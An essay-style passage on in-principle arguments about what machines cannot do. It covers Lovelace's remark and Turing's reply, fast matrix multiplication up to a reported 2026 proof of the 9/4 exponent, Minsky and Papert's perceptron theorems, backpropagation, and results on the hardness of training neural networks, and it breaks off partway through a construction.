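# In-principle arguments about the limits of machines that reflected the technology of their time

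## What it means to say that a machine cannot do something in principle

An in-principle argument about machines is an argument that no machine can do a certain thing, however much engineering improves. This is a stronger claim than a forecast. Someone who doubts that machines will write good poetry within ten years may be wrong about the date but right that the task is hard, whereas someone who holds that no machine could ever do it has ruled out every device that anyone might build. People have made such arguments about originality, learning, chess, grammar and understanding since the 1840s, when the only general-purpose computer existed only as plans. Some of the arguments still stand, but others failed, often because they generalized to all machines from an accurate description of the machines of their time.

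An early and much-quoted example goes back to Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, her 1843 commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never completed. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Later readers turned the remark into a claim about computers in general. Written out in full, their argument has three lines, and so do most others of its type:

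1. Machines of kind K cannot do task T.
2. Every possible machine is of kind K.
3. So no machine can do T.

In the argument built on Lovelace's remark, K is the class of machines that only carry out orders people know how to give, and T is originating something. The scope premise is the claim that every possible machine is of kind K. People rarely state it because it seems obvious. It tends to reflect the technology of its period, since anyone who asks what machines are like looks at the ones that exist. K may be a type of hardware, a style of programming, or just the methods anyone has thought of so far. An era-bound argument is an in-principle argument whose scope premise was true only of the machines or methods of its time.

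Showing that a scope premise is false removes one reason for thinking that no machine can do T, but it doesn't show that some machine can. Whatever the arguer showed about machines of kind K remains true, and it may be a theorem.

### What a claimed limit rests on

A claim that a machine cannot do something may rest on a theorem about all computers, a theorem about one class of machine, an estimate of the resources required, or a generalisation from machines already seen. How much trust the claim deserves depends on which of these supports it.

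In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) informally stated a theorem about all digital computers that he had proved in the 1930s. However long it runs, and even with unlimited memory, any such computer will give a wrong answer, or none, to some yes-or-no questions about how other machines will behave, such as whether a given machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing did not think this put machines below people, because nobody had shown that people escape similar limits. Strictly, the theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules and never run out of memory. Extending it to every machine requires a scope premise, in this case the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by rote with pen and paper.

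Nobody can prove the thesis, because "calculate by rote" is an informal idea. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a broader version of it on physical grounds. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. If all of that holds, no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. Fox regards most pronouncements about what machines will never do as naive or unimaginative, but he accepts this as one of only two limits that apply to every machine. The other is the laws of physics. Fox grants that those laws are not fully known, so the premise could turn out to be false, but overturning it would take new physics and not just a new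 kind of chip.

A theorem about one class of machine is just as certain but covers much less. *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by the MIT researchers Minsky and Papert, proves theorems of this type about the perceptron, a device that weighs the results of many small tests on an input and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Whether such a theorem shows a limit of machines in general depends entirely on the scope premise, which the proof does nothing to establish.

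An estimate of the number of steps a task requires can be used to argue that no machine will ever perform enough steps to finish it, even though a machine could do so given enough time. But the number depends on the method, usually the best one the estimator knows, and a better method would need fewer steps. The estimate becomes a firm limit only when someone proves that no method could use fewer steps, and such proofs are hard to find.

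Many everyday claims that machines lack some ability rest only on a generalisation from the machines people have seen. This is a sensible rule of thumb for the next machine of the same make, but a poor guide to machines of a new kind. People also tend to combine it with better evidence without noticing, as when a speaker cites a theorem about one class of machine and the audience, drawing on experience, extends the conclusion to other machines.

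### A worked example: solving linear equations

Arithmetic is an unusually clear case, because the supposed limit and the real one are both numbers. The schoolbook way to solve n linear equations in n unknowns, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time by subtracting multiples of one equation from another. The work grows as the cube of n. In 1843 Lovelace counted the rounds of multiplying and subtracting to show how few punched cards the Analytical Engine would need. Her scheme takes 330 rounds for ten equations, and (n³ − n)/3 for n equations.

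Minsky and Papert used the same problem to show how little computer scientists understood about computation. They wrote that every computer scientist "knows" (their quotation marks) that solving n equations takes on the order of n³ multiplications, but that even if the figure was right, nobody knew how to begin to prove it.

It was wrong. In the same year, the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a faster method in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal* (1969). The method starts from the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which the computer scientist Markus Bläser writes out in a survey of the subject. If the entries of the two matrices are x and y, with subscripts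 for row and column, the top right entry of the result should be x₁₁y₁₂ + x₁₂y₂₂. Strassen's method computes x₁₁(y₁₂ − y₂₂) and (x₁₁ + x₁₂)y₂₂ and adds them, and the unwanted x₁₁y₂₂ terms cancel. That entry still takes two multiplications, but the method uses each of the two products again in another entry, and reusing products in this way saves one multiplication over the whole grid.

One can then cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as numbers, and repeat the trick inside each block. Doubling n now multiplies the work by seven, instead of eight with the ordinary method, so the number of steps grows as about n^2.81 (the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7). Strassen showed that the same exponent holds for inverting a matrix and for solving n linear equations, provided that no division by zero occurs. Bunch and Hopcroft (1974), in *Triangular factorization and inversion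 by fast matrix multiplication*, removed that condition for all invertible matrices.

Anyone who believed that n³ multiplications were necessary could have cited a proof that seemed to support them. Strassen cited a 1965 result by Klyuev and Kokovkin-Shcherbak that Gaussian elimination is optimal if one operates only on whole rows and whole columns. The theorem is correct, and Strassen's method does not contradict it, because the method works on blocks. The restriction to rows and columns fairly described how people solved equations, but equations can also be solved in other ways. Harry Lewis, introducing a reprint of Strassen's paper, suggests that Strassen may have been trying to prove that n³ multiplications were necessary when he found the faster method.

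The exponent kept falling, to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It could not fall below 2, because the result has n² entries and any method must produce them all, but many researchers expected it to reach 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that he had colleagues who were extremely confident of 2, and that he doubted them because he had seen no strong argument on either side.

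In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof was non-constructive, meaning it showed that fast methods exist without giving one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an explicit method that comes as close to 9/4 as one likes. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that OpenAI's style of argument could not yield anything lower. Like the theorem from 1965, their result applied to one class of methods, and by itself it gave no more reason than the earlier theorem had to think that the search was over.

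This time it was over. On 24 November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which established that no arithmetic method can beat 9/4. In outline, as Maier explains, the proof supposes that a better method exists and uses it again and again to shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Their cost would eventually drop below a minimum that a separate proof guarantees, so the better method cannot exist. For two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors, the successive figures compare as follows:

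| Figure | Steps grow as | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What "every computer scientist knew" in 1969 | n³ | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen's method, 1969 | n^2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Best method known in 2024 | n^2.371 | about 3 billion |
| Exact exponent, proved in 2026 | n^2.25 | 1 billion |

Constants do matter in practice. Strassen's guarantee at this size is roughly 800 billion operations, against 2,000 billion for the usual way of multiplying, and the methods with the lowest exponents are of no practical use. But the top and bottom rows of the table differ in a way unrelated to constants. The thousand billion was the number of operations needed by the best known method, and it fell when someone found a better one. The last row is a lower bound for every method that works by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, including those that nobody has thought of. Maier gives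 the exact bound as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upwards, even if additions are not counted. At n = 10,000 that is half a billion, however fast the hardware.

Even this limit has a scope, which is explicit in the theorem. It does not cover methods that manipulate the binary digits of the numbers instead of adding and multiplying them whole. The theorem also concerns matrix multiplication. Fast matrix multiplication gives a fast way to solve linear equations, but there may be faster ways that do not use it, so the 9/4 theorem does not by itself settle the question that Minsky and Papert asked.

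### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Lovelace was writing about one machine, not every machine that anyone could build, and her remark is careful in context. She opened the note that contains it by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, and added that people who have overrated a thing tend to undervalue it afterwards. She wrote that the engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, and that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. In another note she supposed that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

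The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in 1949 that Lovelace's words left open whether someone might build electronic equipment that could learn; it merely had not seemed to her that the machines built or planned in her time had that property. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, meaning that with a suitable program it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, then Babbage's engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed.

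Much of the remark's later force comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "what we know how to order." Every computer carries out its program, and in that sense it still does only what people have ordered, but it can produce results that nobody foresaw. Turing, who reported that machines often surprised him, attributed the contrary view to an assumption common among philosophers and mathematicians that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. The objection works only if the phrase means results that the programmers already know how to reach. That description fit computers when a person had to plan every operation, but it does not fit the system that produced the 9/4 proof. Nobody at OpenAI could have dictated the steps, and much of the field expected a different answer.

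Turing also considered claims that a machine will never do X, where X might be being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, or doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for such claims, which he thought came from their experience of machines. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for a slightly different one. Turing wrote, "Naturally he concludes that these are necessary properties of machines in general." He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English. In the terms used here, the support is a generalisation from machines already seen, and the word "necessary" tacitly adds the scope premise.

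One item on the list was that a machine could never show as much "diversity of behaviour" as a man. Turing answered that this was just a way of saying that it could not have much storage capacity. He measured a digital machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 and can respond to any given input in at most three ways. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000, or about 2^165,000 possible states. Machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before, and people had mistaken this shortage of memory for something inherent in machines.

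This reply explains why people believed the claims. It does not show that a machine can be kind or fall in love, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Memory is not enough either, since something has to fill it. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in five minutes of typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed building a simple machine and teaching it. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

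### The kinds of system behind the later arguments

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the late 1950s to the 1980s, uses programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. People write both the rules and the symbols by hand, so such a program contains the knowledge that someone has managed to put into rules and whatever follows from it.

A neural network comes closer to Turing's proposal. It is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A training program sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The designers want the network to generalise, which means performing well on cases that were not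 in the training examples. The perceptron is an early, simple relative of these networks. Later networks have hidden layers, which are units between input and output whose weights also come from training.

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes grammar rules or facts into it, and its developers can read its weights but can't tell from them what it will do.

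Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece can depend on everything before it, so the written steps serve as a kind of working memory. A model that must answer at once lacks this memory and is a more restricted machine, so a limit proved for it need not hold for the same model with room to write.

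## Perceptrons: what was proved about one layer and what was concluded about neural networks

Frank Rosenblatt, a scientist at Cornell University, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) recounts that in 1958 the United States Navy presented a version that ran on an IBM 704 computer, and that Rosenblatt told *The New Yorker* it was a self-organised machine that could learn. A hardware version, the Mark I, detected patterns with a 20-by-20 grid of sensors. The sensors were connected to 512 association units, which fed eight output units. Each association unit was wired to at most 40 sensors. These figures come from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

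Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs. The wiring from the sensors, usually random, stayed fixed. To train an output unit, the operator showed the machine a pattern. If the unit's output was correct, the weights stayed the same. If the output was no when it should have been yes, training slightly increased the weight from every association unit that had responded to the pattern. If it was yes when it should have been no, training slightly decreased those weights.

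Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any set of weights sorts the training patterns correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The usual proof treats a set of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and compares the current arrow with one that works. Every correction increases the overlap between the two by at least a fixed amount, so the overlap grows at least in proportion to the number of corrections, k. But the current arrow's length grows no faster than the square root of k, because the weights are corrected only when they point the wrong way for a pattern. Since the overlap cannot grow faster than the arrow's length, the corrections must eventually stop.

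The theorem does not establish which patterns have suitable weights. Minsky and Papert remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question. The theorem also allows the search to take any finite time. As Minsky and Papert pointed out in their book, a real perceptron has a finite number of possible settings, so trying them all would also eventually find a solution.

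### Tests, weights and order

In Minsky and Papert's notation, a picture X is a set of active points on a grid, and φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ are the perceptron's small tests, each of which gives 1 or 0. With weights α₁, α₂, …, αₙ and threshold θ, the answer is yes exactly when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

Unless the tests are restricted, this definition excludes nothing, because a single test could compute the whole answer. Even very simple tests are enough if the machine has all of them. A mask is a test that checks whether every point in a certain set is active, and Minsky and Papert proved that any yes-or-no property of pictures on a finite grid is a weighted sum of masks. But a grid of n points has 2ⁿ masks, or about 10¹²⁰ for the 400 points of the Mark I. So whether a perceptron can compute something is a question about the resources it would need.

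Minsky and Papert measured the difficulty of a property partly by its order, the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute the property with tests that each look at no more than k points. Convexity has an order of at most 3, however large the grid. A figure is not convex if it contains two points whose midpoint lies outside it, so a perceptron can check each pair of points together with their midpoint, give every violation a weight of −1, and output yes only if there are no violations. A property that seems to concern the whole figure therefore reduces to many small checks. Surprisingly, Minsky and Papert found that other properties that look just as simple do not reduce in this way at all.

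### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a threshold unit reads the two inputs directly, with weights α and β and threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or it must meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the answer is yes, so α > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the answer is yes, so β > θ.
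- For inputs 1 and 1 the answer is no, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training cannot find any that do.

Adding one hidden unit fixes this. In Olazaran's example network, both inputs feed the output unit with weight 1 and also feed a hidden unit that fires only when both are active. The hidden unit feeds the output unit with weight −2.

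| Inputs | Hidden unit h | Total at the output (x₁ + x₂ − 2h) | Output (1 if the total is above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense computes exclusive-or easily. The hidden unit in the table is just a mask on two points, so exclusive-or has order 2. In 1967 Minsky and Papert worked through nearly the same inequalities for the opposite function, called the case "almost trivial", and used it to introduce the method behind a much stronger result. Popular accounts nevertheless often focus on exclusive-or. Lehigh University Libraries' online exhibit page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, for example, lists it as one of the primary problems that Minsky and Papert found.

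### The parity theorem

The parity problem is to decide whether the number of active points is odd. For two points, this is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n points has order n, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one test that depends on every point on the grid.

1. Suppose a perceptron of order K computes parity. Rewrite its tests as masks of at most K points each, which is always possible. The test "a is active and b is not", for example, equals the mask on a minus the mask on a and b together.
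2. Shuffling the points does not change how many are active, so it does not change the right answer. For each of the n! ways to shuffle them, the perceptron with its masks moved accordingly still computes parity. Now average the weights over all these shuffled perceptrons. Where the right answer is yes, every one of their totals is above the threshold, so the average is too. Where it is no, every total is at or below the threshold, and so is the average. The averaged perceptron therefore computes parity as well.
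3. In the averaged perceptron, all masks of the same size have the same weight, because the shuffles carry each mask to every other mask of its size equally often. Call the weight for size j αⱼ.
4. If m points are active, the number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j points out of m, which is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!. This is a polynomial in m of degree j. The total minus the threshold is therefore a polynomial P(m) of degree at most K.
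5. Parity requires P to be negative at m = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. (If P is exactly zero at some even m, raising the threshold very slightly makes it negative and changes no answer.) So P crosses zero at least n times. A polynomial of degree K can cross zero at most K times, so K is at least n. Since no test can look at more than n points, the order is exactly n.

The exclusive-or network above is the case n = 2. Its masks have weights α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −2, so P(m) = m − m(m − 1) − 0.5, which is −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for m = 0, 1 and 2.

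The size of the weights is just as serious a problem. A perceptron that computes parity with masks needs every possible mask. To keep its totals above 2 for odd numbers and below 0 for even ones, the weight on the mask that covers all n points must be larger than 2ⁿ in magnitude. For 20 points, it needs about a million masks and a largest weight of more than a million. A machine that learns by small fixed corrections would need to be shown the full pattern at least 2ⁿ times to build up that weight, which Minsky and Papert called "practically fatal" for such machines.

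A different kind of test avoids the explosion, and the same 1967 paper contains the formula for it. The first test is whether at least one point is active, the second is whether at least two are, and so on up to n, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The weighted sum is then 1 if the number of active points is odd and 0 if it is even. For twenty points, twenty of these tests replace a million masks. Each test depends on all twenty points, as the theorem requires, but is itself an ordinary threshold unit, so the machine is a network with one hidden layer. Minsky and Papert listed machines of this design in their book, under the name Gamba perceptrons. They also stressed that simple programs on ordinary computers could recognise all the patterns that gave perceptrons trouble. They presented the theorem as a result about one way of combining evidence, not as a limit on machines.

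### Connectedness in four figures

Connectedness, the property of being all in one piece, seems more relevant to vision than parity does. Minsky and Papert gave a short proof that no diameter-limited perceptron can detect it. In such a perceptron, each test can examine only the points inside a small circle of fixed size.

The proof needs four figures that differ only at their ends. In one such set, each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above the other. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

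| Left stroke joins the middle bar to | Right stroke joins the middle bar to | In one piece? |
|---|---|---|
| the top bar | the top bar | No, the bottom bar is loose |
| the bottom bar | the top bar | Yes |
| the top bar | the bottom bar | Yes |
| the bottom bar | the bottom bar | No, the top bar is loose |

If the bars are long enough, no single test can cover both ends. The total for the first figure must be at or below the threshold. Moving the left stroke down makes the figure connected, so it must raise the total past the threshold, by some positive amount a. Moving only the right stroke down must also raise the total past the threshold, by some positive amount b. When both strokes are moved, the tests near each end give the same results as when only that end's stroke was moved, and nothing else changes, so the total rises by a + b. This puts the total even further above the threshold,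 so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The argument has the same form as the one for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs.

A longer proof covers perceptrons of limited order. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some of the tests would each have to depend on many hundreds of points, too many for the tests to be meaningfully called local.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better at these tasks. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which is which. This is a good reply if the aim is to model what people see at a glance. But people can also trace a pattern with a finger or count dots one by one, and a machine that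 adds up all its evidence in a single step can't work through a pattern this way.

### The judgment about many layers

The theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights and restricted tests. The book offers an opinion about machines with more layers in section 13.2. Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and see no reason to suppose that any would carry over to a many-layered version. But they think the question deserves study, and invite others "to elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" (reprinted in Olazaran). They add that someone may discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why there is none.

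Anyone who concluded from the book that neural networks were a dead end needed this judgment as a scope premise. Unusually for a scope premise, the people who held it wrote it down, labelled it as intuition and invited others to refute it. It also had a real basis, because in 1969 nobody had a dependable way to work out how much each layer of a multilayer machine had contributed to a wrong answer. In a one-layer machine, it is clear from a wrong answer which way each weight should move, but with hidden units the error may come from any layer.

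### How far the book was responsible for the decline

Researchers knew about this gap long before the book appeared. Olazaran cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one layer. Hawkins noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found general criteria for training the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt's 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently and how to separate a figure from its background. Rosenblatt counted the second problem, which is close to the connectedness problem, among the most baffling.

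At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group experimented in the early 1960s with networks that had two trainable layers. One procedure worked on small examples, but it did not lead to a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and gave this as a reason for leaving the field. The group's rule for a single layer later succeeded commercially in modems and telephone echo cancellers. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, met the same obstacle while its funding was running out. By 1966 it had hired one of Minsky's students and turned to building a robot controlled by symbolic programs.

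These dates are strong evidence that the book did not kill the field. Two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks about three years before *Perceptrons* came out, although IISc Connect names the rivalry between Rosenblatt and the two MIT researchers as a key reason AI took nearly half a century to show its power. Rosenblatt carried on, but a former official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Much of this testimony comes from interviews held some twenty years later, when the people involved had reputations to defend. But Hawkins's review and Rosenblatt's list were written at the time, and both describe the same technical difficulty.

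The publication date understates Minsky's influence, however. He had printed his main objections in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences for years. Charles Rosen, who led the work at the Stanford Research Institute, said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The book may have done more to delay the revival than to cause the decline. In the 1970s Paul Werbos had a training method equivalent to the one that later succeeded, and by his account Minsky was not interested. Minsky himself said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969 and that the book had stopped them. On this evidence, the lack of a training method was the main reason the work stalled, and the book then helped persuade outsiders that the stall was permanent.

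Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told the story as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one modelling the mind with artificial neurons and the other with programs, lived in harmony until the arrival of a rich lord, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second sister wanted the money for herself and sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the first, Snow White. They came back with the heart of a pig. Papert meant that people read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had shown "something much less than this".

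Papert admitted to some hostility, and to believing that misleading applications were wasting research money. But he said that more than half of the book reports things that perceptrons can do. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of asking whether a mechanism is good rather than which tasks it is good for. He describes the theorems fairly but is too kind to the book as a whole, because section 13.2 encouraged the wider conclusion, and in the introduction Minsky and Papert dismiss most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

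### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a practical method for training hidden layers. Rosenblatt had already used the name in 1962 for a similar idea that he could not turn into a general procedure, and *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of university course notes, traces the mathematical core to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa.

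One obstacle had been the abrupt threshold. When a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the unit's weighted sum. A small change in any weight then changes the output slightly, and calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the weight. Widrow later wrote that this idea had never occurred to people in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost exclusively with abrupt thresholds.

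The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0, the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 1, and the desired output is 0.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit's sum is 0, so its value is 0.5. The output unit's sum is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is 0.622, which is too high.
2. Compute the output unit's error signal, which is the desired change multiplied by the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is the output times one minus the output. This gives (0 − 0.622) × 0.622 × 0.378 = −0.146.
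3. Pass the blame back. Nobody has specified what the hidden unit should have done, so its error signal is the output's signal, multiplied by the weight that connects them and by the hidden unit's own slope: −0.146 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.037.
4. Change each weight by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value that passed along it, times a learning rate, here 1. The second weight becomes 1 − 0.146 × 0.5 = 0.927, and the first becomes 0 − 0.037 × 1 = −0.037.

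On the next forward pass, the network gives 0.612, slightly closer to 0. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the signals that come back from all the units it feeds, and this step repeats layer by layer. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

With this method, a network with one hidden unit learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations, and a network with four hidden units learned the parity of four inputs after 45,200. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge, but they had no convergence theorem. A method that only reduces the error can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse even though a better setting exists elsewhere. They reported that this rarely mattered in the many simulations they ran. Minsky and Papert had expected a theorem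 to settle the question of many layers, but it was settled by experiments.

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave a more striking demonstration with NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that learned to pronounce written English. Olazaran reports that after training on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on a passage it had not seen.

### What universal approximation leaves out

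Theorems about what many-layered networks can represent did not settle the dispute. The best known are the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. The theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any margin of error, however small, everywhere in the region.

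Minsky and Papert had already proved that a perceptron with enough masks can compute any property of a finite picture. This did not make perceptrons practical, because a picture of n points could require 2ⁿ masks. Similarly, the universal approximation theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but the number of hidden units it needs may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorems also do not guarantee that backpropagation or any other training method will find the right weights, or that a network that fits its training examples will generalise. Hawkins knew in 1961 that several layers could compute any logical function, but this did not help anyone train them.

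### The 1988 reply on scaling

Minsky and Papert replied in an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, which Olazaran quotes. They wrote that backpropagation is merely one way to compute a slope, and that the method that uses the slope is ordinary hill-climbing. People had known since the early days of cybernetics, they argued, that hill-climbing solves easy problems but almost always becomes impractical for large, complex ones. They said nobody could tell whether 45,200 trials for the parity of four inputs was a good or bad result without knowing why it took so many. Papert made the same complaint about the 2,232 presentations for exclusive-or. He wrote that the new theories might rest on quicksand, because all the evidence came from "toy-sized problems", and networks, like brute-force search programs, "scale very badly".

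Minsky and Papert were right that no theory predicted which problems the method could solve. Their forecast that it would fail on large problems was less well supported, because they generalised from earlier hill-climbing and search programs to a kind of network that nobody had yet tried at scale.

The epilogue also claims that many-layered networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness. This is false if it covers networks of any depth. The first layers of a network can mark one active point. Each later layer can then mark every active point that is already marked or has a marked neighbour, which a threshold unit can work out from six inputs. After enough layers, the marks cover the whole connected piece containing the first point, so the figure is connected exactly when every active point is marked. Such a network may need about as many layers as the grid has points.

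The standard of efficiency had also changed. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s an efficient method meant one that needed a few thousand trials, and that a million was no longer so bad. Papert was probably right that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the machines of 1970, so faster computers do not explain why backpropagation arrived so late. But faster computers did make it possible to go beyond toy problems. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models with many billions of weights.

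## Arguments that large neural networks could not be trained or would not generalise

Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find good weights or to produce a network that would generalise. In the late 1980s and early 1990s there were serious mathematical reasons to expect problems with both. The theorems and formulas behind those reasons are correct, but the pessimistic conclusions also depended on assumptions about how people would build and train networks, which proved less reliable.

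### The hardness of finding weights

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied one of the smallest networks with hidden units. It has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units that read every input, and one threshold unit for the output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network give the desired output for every example in a given list.

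This problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. In set splitting, one has some items and some groups of items, and must colour each item red or blue so that no group is all one colour. Take three items, with items 1 and 2 forming one group and items 2 and 3 another. The training examples are:

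- 000, with the answer yes
- 100, 010 and 001 (one for each item), with the answer no
- 110 and 011 (one for each group), with the answer yes

Suppose that the output unit answers yes only when both hidden units do. Then each single-item input must be rejected by at least one hidden unit. An item is coloured red if the first unit rejects its input, and blue otherwise. If items 1 and 2 were both red, the first unit would accept 000 but reject 100 and 010. Since a threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs, it would have to reject 110 as well, but the right answer for 110 is yes. So any weights that work give a valid colouring, and Blum and Rivest show that any valid colouring gives weights that work. Six further examples, which use three extra inputs, rule out other ways of using the output unit.

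Blum and Rivest thought their theorem supported the view that training neural networks is "intrinsically difficult". Stephen Judd, whose work inspired theirs, had shown that for some networks it is hard to get even two-thirds of the examples right. Later work has strengthened the hardness results. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, by Abrahamsen et al., shows that the general problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than anything in NP.

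These results did not stop people from training networks, for two reasons. First, they concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method handles every possible set of examples (assuming, as most experts do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution), but photographs and sentences do not encode set-splitting problems, as the hard examples in the proof do. Second, the theorem fixes the network in advance. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network, or a different encoding of the inputs, might make the same examples easy to fit. They gave the example of a three-unit network whose output unit computes exclusive-or. Training it can still be NP-complete, but a perceptron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that the three-unit network can, and a standard method finds its weights quickly.

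Making the network bigger can remove the difficulty altogether. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, show that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different examples of d numbers each. Its hidden units output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can write the weights down without any search:

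1. Choose d weights that turn each example into a single number, so that no two examples get the same number. All n hidden units share these weights.
2. Sort the examples by that number. Set the thresholds so that the first hidden unit responds to every example, the second to all but the lowest, the third to all but the lowest two, and so on.
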